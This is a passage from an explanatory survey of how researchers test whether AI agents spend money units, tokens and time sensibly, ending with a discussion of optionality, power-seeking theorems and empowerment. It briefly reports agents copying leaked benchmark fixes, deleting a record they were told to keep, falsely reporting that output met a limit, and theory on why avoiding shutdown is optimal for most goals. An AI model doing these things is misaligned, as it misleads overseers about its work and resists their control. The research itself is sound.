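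A low score also does not necessarily mean that a model wasted resources. GPT-5.4 declined to answer 47 per cent of the answerable questions, and Gemini declined 59 per cent. On the questions that could be answered with a search requiring few units, GPT-5.4 used few units but often guessed from memory, and only 25 per cent of its answers were correct even by a more lenient measure. Sonnet exceeded the budget on 74 per cent of these questions and Gemini on 99 per cent, but mostly by small amounts. With a budget of 90 units, Sonnet used 122 on average and Gemini 116, an excess not much larger than the charge for reading one more document.

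The success rates are probably a little too high. A Claude model graded the open-ended answers, and a person who checked 96 of its decisions disagreed with eight, all of them answers the model had accepted. Four other agents, which worked in coding environments, scored between 44.6 and 53.6 per cent on economic consistency, but their reported costs came from a hidden measure based largely on running time, so their scores are not evidence about priced choices.

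Wu and colleagues also rank agents by subtracting a weighted cost from the success rate. They divide an agent's average cost by 441, the highest average among the scripts, and multiply the result by a weight, here called w. Sonnet then scores 0.240 − 0.469w and GPT-5.4 scores 0.039 − 0.220w, so Sonnet is ahead only if w is below about 0.81. Further observation of the two models could not settle which ranks higher, because Sonnet has both the higher success rate and the higher cost, and the ranking depends on the choice of w.

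### A budget is not a price

To see whether agents take the budget into account, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 under three budgets on the 115 questions that need deep research. The successful route costs about 322 units. With a budget of 202, too low for that route, GPT-5.4 never bought deep research. With 370 it bought it once, and with 644 three times, or on 2.6 per cent of the questions.

This apparent failure to respond may be consistent with the formula, which doesn't require an agent to spend more just because it can. If the answer is worth less than 240λ, buying nothing is right at every budget. Extreme thrift could therefore explain the result. So could a habit of answering without looking anything up, since GPT-5.4 made no tool calls in 64 to 79 per cent of these attempts.

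Questions that a cheap search can answer give clearer evidence, because on these questions the formula does not reward extra spending once the agent has found the answer.

| Average units spent | Budget 90 | Budget 240 | Budget 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when their budgets were larger. Gemini bought deep research on one of the 72 questions at each of the two lower budgets and on 14 at the highest. An agent that was sure of its answer and disliked spending would not have spent the extra units. The models may have used them to check answers they weren't sure of, which can be reasonable. They may also have taken a large budget as a hint that the question was hard.

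That hint is accurate in both worked examples. An agent could pass them by following a rule of buying deep research whenever the budget allows it, without judging the evidence. The size of the budget therefore carries information about the task, which is a problem for separability. Wu and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the question fixed, which is the right way to expose such a rule.

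An experiment on program repair suggests that a stated budget may have very little effect of its own. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) told a small open coding model that it had 1,532 tokens for a task but didn't enforce the limit. It used 9,281 tokens on average, compared with 10,088 when the prompt mentioned no budget. In other runs, where they enforced the limit, the model solved 57.9 per cent of the tasks when the prompt stated the budget and 60.7 per cent when an unrelated sentence of similar length replaced it. The difference was not statistically significant. With no added sentence, the model solved only 53.5 per cent, so stating the budget would have seemed to help if that had been the only comparison.

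Reminding models of their budget doesn't solve the problem either. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also put a price on each tool call, and in its tests strong models often exceeded a hard budget despite receiving a budget update after every call.

### Changing the prices

Since the units are invented, the results could depend on the particular prices chosen. Wu and colleagues tested this by multiplying each action's price by a random factor, between a half and two in one version and between a third and three in the other. For each type of decision, they drew 50,000 sets of prices and compared the cost of the route they considered right with that of a contrasting poor one. The order of the two costs never changed in the first version and stayed the same in at least 99.9 per cent of draws in the second.

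Simple arithmetic explains much of this stability. On the notation question, doubling every price on the cheap route brings it to 164 units, and halving every price on the expensive route brings it to 182, so no combination of twofold changes can reverse their order. Threefold changes could, since the totals could reach 246 and about 121, but only if nearly all the prices moved to opposite extremes at once. The check therefore shows that the ranking of the two routes by cost doesn't depend on fine details of the price list, as a dominance verdict requires, provided both routes find the answer.

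Other verdicts are more sensitive to the overall price level. If every price doubled, the answer to the album question would have to be worth 480λ to justify deep research, and if every price halved, 120λ would be enough. The right decision may therefore change even though the order of the costs stays the same. Strict success could also change, because a 10 per cent rise would take the cheap route on the notation question from 82 to 90.2 units, over its budget of 90, unless the designers recalculated the budget.

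The check also can't show whether agents treat the unit as a cost, because Wu and colleagues recalculated the prices of fixed routes without running any agents. The result would be the same even if an agent ignored prices completely. To find out whether prices affect an agent's choices, a tester has to change the prices it sees and let it choose again.

One such test would be to multiply every price and the budget by the same number, such as ten. The agent could still afford exactly the same actions, so its choices should stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Five commercial models changed how often they cooperated when the experimenters rescaled all the payoffs, which in theory should make no difference.

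In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions, a fixed total budget of $10,000 and a stated price per web search, which they varied. At $25 a search, a model could afford 400 searches. Most models searched less as the price rose but still systematically went over budget. Two models, from Meta and Mistral, hardly responded to the price.

In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a series of 60 items of eight kinds and let it buy a limited number of tools. Each tool earned a point for the current item and for every later item of the same kind. In an abstract version, the items were coloured balls, and the model bought a tool just by saying so. In another version, they were maths problems, and the model had to write code for each purchase. Wang and Xu varied the visible price of a tool from 0 to 24 points. At 24 points, hardly any kind of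 item came up often enough for a tool to earn back its price.

With balls, Haiku bought a tool on first seeing a new kind of ball in 14 to 35 per cent of cases when tools were free, depending on how many it could buy, and in only 1 to 6 per cent when they cost 24 points. When it had to write code, it bought one in 85 to 100 per cent of cases at every price. Price thus affected Haiku's purchases in one setting but hardly at all in the other, so a tester has to check each setting separately, as with attitudes to risk.

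Although Haiku responded to the price, it still lost points. When allowed three purchases at 24 points each, it lost an average of 33.4 points in the ball game and 38.5 when writing code. It would have finished at zero if it had bought nothing. Some of these purchases may have been reasonable gambles, because Haiku didn't know how often each kind of item would return. But the design also allows a test of dominance that doesn't require a value for λ, since prices and rewards are both in points. If fewer than 24 items remain, counting the current one, a tool that costs 24 points can't earn back its price even if every remaining item is of the right kind. An agent that wants points and knows how many items remain makes a dominated choice if it still buys the tool.

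## Tokens, compute and time: resources an agent uses by thinking

EcoAgent-Bench and AllocBench use invented units. Tokens, compute and time don't have to be invented, because an agent uses them on every task. They would be convenient yardsticks if using them needlessly revealed something about the agent's preferences. But an agent has to decide how much to think before it knows how much thinking the task needs, so it matters how well agents can predict their own use.

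### How well agents predict their own use

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, answering questions that need several searches, repairing real software and managing a simulated warehouse. The warehouse task had a budget of money, weeks and storage space, while the other three had token budgets.

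Lin and colleagues first have the agent do the task with no budget, and record every turn and the resources it uses. They then replay the record to the same model, stopping after each turn to tell it how much it has used so far and ask how much more it will need. The model gives a lower and an upper limit, or answers that it can't finish within a stated budget. Suppose a run took 2,000 tokens, 800 of them in the first three turns. After turn three, an estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 would be correct, because 1,200 tokens remained. They ask during a replay because answering also takes tokens, which would otherwise add to the total the model is predicting.

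Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating. The paper gives a correlation of about 0.35 both for the accuracy of the intervals and for the simpler judgment of whether a run would succeed. On the search questions, for example, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8 per cent against 71.1 per cent), but its intervals contained the true figure less often (23.1 per cent against 36.5 per cent).

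The models were also too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model declared it impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded.

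The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved 91 per cent of the tokens on failed warehouse runs, but the designers had put half of the warehouse targets out of reach. Warehouse runs also accounted for 176 of the model's 183 false alarms. On software repairs the model would have saved 19.5 per cent with no false alarms, and on search questions it would have saved nothing.

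### Bad forecasts and bad choices

An agent that wastes tokens on a hopeless task may still have consistent preferences. Suppose success is worth 5,000 tokens to an agent, and it expects that spending another 1,000 will give it a 70 per cent chance of success. By its own estimate, continuing is worth 0.7 × 5,000 − 1,000 = 2,500 tokens, so it should continue. If the true chance is only 10 per cent, continuing is worth 0.1 × 5,000 − 1,000 = −500 tokens. The agent has misjudged its chances but acted sensibly given its estimate. The optimism reported in *BAGEN* would lead to this kind of waste.

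Other evidence points to poor forecasting. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban runs labelled with the correct estimates, its accuracy at judging whether a run could succeed rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. The training taught it to estimate rather than to be thrifty. Its intervals improved less, and even after further training they contained the true figure only 47 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their token use before starting a coding task, and found that the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use.

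In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked models to read a task description and then choose their own reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. The models' choices had no consistent advantage over random assignment.

To find a dominated choice, a tester would need an agent that believes its task is hopeless, can stop without penalty, and carries on anyway. *BAGEN* doesn't test for this, because the agents gave their estimates in a replay after the run. A tester could instead tell the agent that unused tokens go towards something it has already chosen for itself, ask for its estimate during the run, and then offer it a chance to stop. If the agent answered "impossible" and then used another 1,000 tokens, its choice would be much harder to defend. Even then, it might doubt its own estimate or think that a partial solution was worth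 having.

### Who spends the tokens, and who pays

Even an agent that forecasts perfectly may have no reason to save tokens, though some developers penalise token use in training. According to Sun and colleagues, the training of the open model Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, and the training of another, Inkling, penalised each token. Such training can make a model briefer, but a habit of brevity is weaker than a preference for saving tokens. A model with that preference would sacrifice some other goal to save tokens.

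Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, a service, such as car repair, whose buyer can't tell even afterwards how much of it they needed. Providers charge users for reasoning tokens but often hide the reasoning, and a user who gets a correct answer doesn't learn whether a cheaper setting would also have produced it.

Visibility is easier to arrange than control. A model writes its tokens one at a time but doesn't automatically receive a running total, so Lin and colleagues put one in the prompt. Control is harder because the user usually chooses the effort level. Sun and colleagues found that this setting worked more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a limit the model adjusted to the difficulty of the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that the user's wording also matters.

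The program that runs the model can also determine how many tokens the model wastes. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built a program that has a model propose several next steps, scores the progress each one makes, and decides which branch to continue. It gives a branch with score V a weight of V^(1/r), where r is the fraction of the token budget or the tool-call budget that remains, whichever is smaller. If one branch scores twice as high as another, the odds of choosing it over the other are two to one when both budgets are full and sixteen to one when r is a quarter, because the exponent is then 4.

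On four sets of questions, this search with a small budget did better than many independent attempts with four times the resources. A better search program was enough to reduce the waste, but a tester who had seen only the token counts might have attributed it to the model's preferences.

### Thinking changes the answer

Separability is the hardest condition for tokens to meet, because an agent uses them to produce its answer. In the shopping tests, the experimenters could lower a kettle's price without changing the kettle, but a tester can't remove half of an agent's reasoning and be sure the answer will stay the same.

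*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes two software tasks on which Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five of its effort levels. On one of them, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The cheapest run therefore looks better than the others on cost and no worse in any other respect, but nobody could know this until all five runs had finished.

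Even then, the comparison depended on the scoring. The researchers chose one task because Opus 5 appeared to have completed only 29 of its 31 operations, which seemed to leave room for improvement. In fact, the other two were marked as missing because of faults in the researchers' checking program. They warn that researchers can learn little about the value of further effort from tasks a model already solves perfectly.

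Sun and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale, with eight models and four benchmarks, using only tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On repairs to large software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the agent called the model 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7. This method is good for measuring overspending but poor for finding dominated choices, because the researchers selected the tasks using results that neither the user nor the model had at the start.

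Less reasoning doesn't always mean fewer tokens either. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls on tasks that took it 5.4 calls at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much. It had to reread a growing history at each call, and this extra reading cost more than the reasoning would have. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. So a tester can't tell from the effort setting which run will use the fewest tokens.

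Sun and colleagues avoid some of this waste with a procedure they call naive laddering, which starts at the lowest effort and moves to the highest only if an outside check rejects the answer. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut its cost by 17.4 per cent compared with always using the highest effort. Some of the gain in success probably comes from having two attempts instead of one. The saving depends on a reliable check of the first answer, and many agents have no such check when they must decide whether to continue.

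### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Several studies suggest that extra thinking can do harm, so a tester may not be able to treat it simply as a benefit to weigh against the resources it uses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Across models, however, accuracy rose with token use on six of nine benchmarks.

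*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed so that models would perform worse when they reasoned for longer. It counts a trend as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than 2 per cent and the confidence intervals don't overlap, or if the error in numerical predictions rises by a set amount. Some combinations of model and task met this standard, but on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks the models kept their high accuracy as their reasoning grew longer.

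Individual tasks can also go from solved to failed as effort rises. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, so its score fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Chance could easily explain this. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of solving each task at both settings, about eight tasks would go from solved to failed by chance (89 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 8). In another test with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

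Some losses do seem to result from what an agent did with the extra effort. At maximum effort, the open model GLM-5.2 cleaned up a software project so thoroughly that it rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the official check. The low-effort run passed. These are single cases, so they can't establish how often extra effort causes harm.

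Extra effort can also raise a score without improving the work. One benchmark accidentally included the official fixes in each project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 per cent at the highest effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. A tester who treated the higher score as the return on the extra tokens would have counted some copied answers as better work.

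Newer models may make better use of extra reasoning. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which places agents in a simulated organisation, higher effort improved the results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the models whose reasoning grew most gained most. Higher effort also raised the cost of a run from $1.05 to $7.54 for Claude Fable 5.2 and from $1.70 to $7.33 for GPT-6 Astra. But *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports that, across 140 runs, the clearest effect of effort was on the resources the agents used, and costlier runs by the same agent weren't consistently better.

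Together, these studies don't support a general rule that more thinking helps or that it hurts. A tester will penalise an agent for useful work if they count every extra token as a loss, or for stopping at the right time if they count every unused token as a missed opportunity.

### Why token counts differ between models

Suppose two agents produce equally good answers, one with 10,000 tokens and the other with 15,000. The second may not have done more work. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may contain more tokens for one model than for another. A large model also does more computation per token than a small one, so the agent that used fewer tokens may have used more compute.

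The counting rule can make an even bigger difference. Kapoor and colleagues report that providers count tokens in different ways. Researchers also use different rules. Li and colleagues count only the tokens a model writes, while in *BAGEN*'s software tasks the count includes what the model reads and writes but excludes history it has already read.

In a run of ten turns, each turn might add 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 300 of them written by the model. Counting only what the model writes gives 3,000 tokens. Adding the new text it reads gives 10,000. If the model rereads the entire conversation every turn, it processes 1,000 tokens in the first turn, 2,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 55,000. Bai and colleagues found that reading accounts for most of the cost of coding agents, so a count of written tokens leaves out most of what these agents cost to run.

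Effort labels such as "high" don't provide a common scale either. According to Sun and colleagues, some developers train a model to respond to these words in its instructions, while others interrupt the reasoning when it reaches a limit. Kapoor and colleagues defined "high" as 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the token budgets behind its settings. Converting tokens into money gives a single scale, but the choice of prices can change which agent looks cheaper.

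Token counts are most useful for comparing runs of the same model on the same task, with the same settings and counting rule. Even then, a tester needs a case in which extra tokens can't improve the answer. In a token version of the test with two identical kettles, the tester could give an agent two commands that return the same file and tell it beforehand that one also prints 5,000 tokens of irrelevant log messages. An agent that believed this and preferred to save tokens would have no reason to choose the longer output, but the tester would still have to establish that preference.

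### Time can't be saved for later

An agent can't save unused time for later as it can money, so finishing early helps only if someone can use the time that follows. Elapsed time also depends on more than the agent's choices. An agent could make the same decisions on a less busy server and finish much sooner. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of agents at once and warn that providers' limits on how often a customer can call a model may have distorted their timing data.

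Sun and colleagues show how much this can matter to a user. They add the cost of waiting to the bill, using the average US wage of $33.54 an hour:

full cost = bill + 33.54 × N / (3,600 × s)

Here N is the number of tokens the model generates and s is its speed in tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take 1,000 seconds, and the waiting costs $9.32. Doubling the speed halves the cost to $4.66. In tests of GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80 per cent of the full cost. However, the formula values waiting time at the user's full wage, even though many users do something else while an agent works.

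Agents can also use more tokens to save time by working in parallel. Suppose one agent reads three long documents in 30 minutes and uses 60,000 tokens. Three agents reading one document each might finish in 10 minutes but use 75,000 tokens, because each has to read the instructions separately. Neither plan dominates the other, so to judge which is better, a tester has to know whether the user values 20 minutes more than 15,000 tokens.

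Waiting isn't always wasteful, since an agent that starts a long test of its program may have nothing useful to do until the test finishes. But waiting can also make information out of date, so an agent that looked up a flight price an hour ago may need to check it again before booking. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to use tools often don't fit the time that has passed. Separability is therefore a problem for time too, because a delay can change the value of what the agent already has.

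### Working for a set time

*AgentTime* tested whether agents can control how long they work. It gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for the whole of a requested period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, and the longest request was typically 16 times the shortest. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5 per cent of the requested length.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
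|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Early | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| Late | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to work. That may be disobedient, but it isn't obviously wasteful. For all three agents, nearly two-thirds of tasks received the same score when the agent was asked to work for the longest time as when it was asked to work for the shortest, and only about a quarter received a higher score. In one computer task, though, Fable scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour.

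Astra's punctuality is no better evidence that it used its time well. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of its on-time runs on tasks that involved a computer or other tools. In 11 it was still making progress or running a necessary job near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then run a command to pause until the time was up. Pausing uses few tokens and satisfies a literal reading of the request. Rechecking uses more tokens and might catch an error. Both take the same time, so a tester can't tell from the time taken which was the better choice.

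The agents could find out the time if they looked for it. When *AgentTime* asked them afterwards how long a run had taken, Sol's typical error was 7 per cent. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and those of the other two agents by a factor of about 2.6. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, models had to judge which of two tasks would take them longer. When the task that looked more complex wasn't the one that took longer, they did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

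In *BAGEN*, agents usually underestimated the tokens they still needed. In *AgentTime*, between 63 and 83 per cent of agents' forecasts of running time were too high. The two papers used different models and tasks, so their results don't conflict. But a tester shouldn't assume that an agent that misjudges its token use will misjudge time in the same direction.

### Deadlines

Time has a clearer value under a deadline, because an agent that runs out of it loses something else. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract within four, five or six minutes. Each side had a private list of the points it would earn for different salaries, holidays and other terms. The agents had no clock, and each message used up time in proportion to its length, as if spoken aloud.

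The version of GPT-5.1 that ran ChatGPT at the time reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when it was told only the total time at the start, and in 97 when every message also stated the time remaining. The offers were worth almost the same in both conditions, but the agents accepted them far more often when they could see the time remaining. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations, so they were able to negotiate.

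The deals that agents lost without a countdown are poor evidence of dominated choices, because an agent that doesn't know its time is nearly up can reasonably hold out for better terms. With the countdown, the agents still failed to agree in about two-thirds of negotiations. Some of these failures may involve dominated choices, such as turning down an acceptable offer with too little time left for another. To find them, a tester would have to check whether each of the last offers was better for the agent than no deal.

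The agents also responded to what they were told about the time, not only to how much they had. They made more deals when repeatedly told that the deadline was approaching, without a figure, than when given a countdown. That message may have worked as an instruction to compromise, much as a reward of 20 coins can suggest which room an experimenter wants a model to enter. When Sehgal and colleagues told agents to keep track of the time themselves, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 35.7 per cent of negotiations, compared with 23.7 per cent with a countdown in the same batch of tests. The same instruction slightly reduced the number of deals for GPT-5 mini.

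An agent can use up the time for a deal by thinking. When given no countdown, the small model Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31.3 per cent of negotiations with reasoning switched off and in none with it switched on. With reasoning on, it generated about 2,500 hidden tokens before each message and ran out of time after a few turns. Whoever chose to switch reasoning on may have caused the loss, even if every offer the model made was sensible.

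### A cost the agents never saw

EcoAgent-Bench contains a measure based on running time that fails nearly all of the six conditions. For the four agents that worked in coding environments, Wu and colleagues couldn't recover which priced actions each agent had chosen. They calculated a cost after each run instead:

cost = 10 + 0.5T + 10M + 5N

T is the running time in seconds, M the number of files the agent modified and N the number of files it created. An agent that worked for 40 seconds and modified one file would have a cost of 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. On a server half as fast, the same work would take 80 seconds and have a cost of 60.

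The agents never saw this formula. They saw a list of prices on which a research request cost 200 units. Suppose an agent avoided that request by searching its files for two minutes. It might have saved a lot by the listed prices, but the search would add 60 units to its hidden cost. An agent that made the request and got a reply in ten seconds would add only 5. The measure could therefore rank the agent that tried to economise below the one that made the request.

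Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't measure whether agents choose economically, and they draw no conclusions about resource use from these runs. Showing the agents the formula would solve the visibility problem but create others. An agent could save 5 units by writing a new file instead of modifying an old one, and 60 by skipping a two-minute test that might have revealed a mistake.

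## Optionality: is it always better to keep more futures within reach?

A tester who counts lost money, tokens or hours has to argue that the agent wants those resources. Optionality seems to avoid that problem, because an agent that can reach more outcomes is free to ignore the ones it doesn't want. Suppose two train tickets cost the same, but only one is fully refundable. The refundable ticket is at least as good as the other, whether or not the passenger decides to travel.

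### The argument from set inclusion

Let A be the set of outcomes an agent can reach after one choice and B the set it can reach after another, and suppose B contains everything in A. Let u(x) be the value of outcome x to the agent. Then, whatever u is, the highest value of u in B is at least as high as the highest value of u in A. The proof takes two lines:

- Let a be the best outcome in A.
- Because a is also in B, the best outcome in B is worth at least u(a).

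The proof doesn't depend on what the agent's goals are, which makes optionality the most general of the candidate yardsticks. It does require three assumptions. First, the agent can pick any outcome in the set and picks the one it values most. Second, considering and refusing the extra outcomes doesn't leave it worse off. Third, nobody else behaves differently because the agent has the extra outcomes available.

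Even when all three hold, the agent may lose nothing by giving up options. A passenger who is certain to travel is no worse off with the non-refundable ticket. To call that purchase a dominated choice, a tester has to show that the passenger might have wanted the refund, so the tester still needs to know something about the agent's goals.

Set inclusion also leaves most pairs of sets unranked. A shop with ten toasters offers more options than a shop with one kettle, but neither range contains the other, and someone who needs a kettle should go to the second shop. The argument therefore doesn't justify ranking sets by how many options they contain. It works best for irreversible actions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later, but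 it can't undo the break.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues offer a way to compare sets when neither contains the other. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. The power of s is then

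POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over many reward functions

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. A third state raises this to 3/4, and in general n states give n/(n + 1). Each extra option adds less power than the one before, so a tester can't add up options lost in separate decisions as if they were sums of money.

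The main theorem is about which choice is best for most goals. Suppose going left leads to one final state, going right leads to a choice of two, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Going left is best in the two that put the 3 on the left, and going right is best in the other four. The general proof works by pairing goals. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, then whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping rewards between matching states produces one that favours the larger set. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

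*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result for environments with many such matches. In an example where an agent can settle in one of four states, including shutdown, avoiding shutdown is best under at least three-quarters of the rearrangements. The paper also extends the analysis to agents that don't choose optimally.

### What follows for a single agent

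A tester has one agent with its own particular goals. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that such an agent acts on its own expectations about reward, and that how it would act under rearranged rewards doesn't affect what it does. Even an agent that values being shut down above everything else counts as seeking power, in Turner's sense, when it shuts itself down, because the definition measures power against the goals in question.

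Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on goals and state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. The theorem gives a tester no reason to think an agent has made a mistake when it takes the path with fewer options.

Seeking power can even be a detour. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3. From the northern state, the agent can end up anywhere the north-east route leads, plus one more place. Yet when rewards are random, going north is best only a third of the time, because it is the better route only for an agent that wants to reach that extra place.

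The number of options also depends on how the tester describes the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. One could reasonably reply that a sensible agent would treat these states as much the same as being switched off, but this requires a judgment about which differences matter to the agent. Ngo's problem of exact return, which made it hard to tell whether a money pump had led an agent back to where it started, required the same judgment.

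An agent may have options that it has no realistic chance of finding. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has a reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but that this hardly gives the reader the power to win. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which are each reached by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment gets 1/2 on average, one that has found the three easy states gets 3/4, and one that has found all five gets 5/6. Giving up a state that the agent could not realistically have found is not a dominated choice, so optionality must also meet the visibility condition.

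### Empowerment

Another measure of optionality is *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about later states. Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

The table shows some simple cases with four buttons and four rooms.

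| What the buttons do | How the agent presses them | Information about the room |
|---|---|---|
| Each opens a different room | All equally often | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Two of them open the same room | All equally often | 1.5 bits |
| Any button opens a random room | All equally often | 0 bits |
| Each opens a different room | Always the first | 0 bits |

The agent with the random buttons visits all four rooms but can't control which one it enters, so its empowerment is rightly zero. The last case is more troublesome. The agent could go to any room, so its classical empowerment is 2 bits, but its actual presses carry no information because an observer could predict them all. They may be predictable simply because the agent knows which room it wants.

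Turner and colleagues object that classical empowerment looks ahead a fixed number of steps. In one of their small example environments, the empowerment score depends on whether that number is odd or even.

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) measure what they call effective empowerment, which is based on the actions an agent actually takes. By this measure, the agent that always presses the first button scores zero. The agents in their experiments pursue many different goals, so their actions vary, but the calculation ignores the goals.

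Counting states doesn't work well for language-model agents, because many different sentences can describe the same situation. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first turns the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers. It then trains two scoring functions to distinguish the observation that actually came later from unrelated ones. One function receives only the current observation, and the other also receives the action. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to identify, the action carried a lot of information about it. EELMA estimates empowerment as the average difference between the two scores.

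In two simple text games, where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. They then applied the method to WebArena, a set of simulated websites. For three of the models, the table shows the share of tasks solved, followed by empowerment.

| Website | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
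| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Online shop | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

On the first three sites, Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and a measure of success that gives less credit the more steps an agent takes. Plain success rates fit less well. On the Reddit site, for example, o3 solved more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o mini but had slightly lower empowerment. The comparison includes only four models, so the high correlations are encouraging but not conclusive. Across all four sites together, the correlation was 0.39, though simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was did worse, at 0.16 or below.

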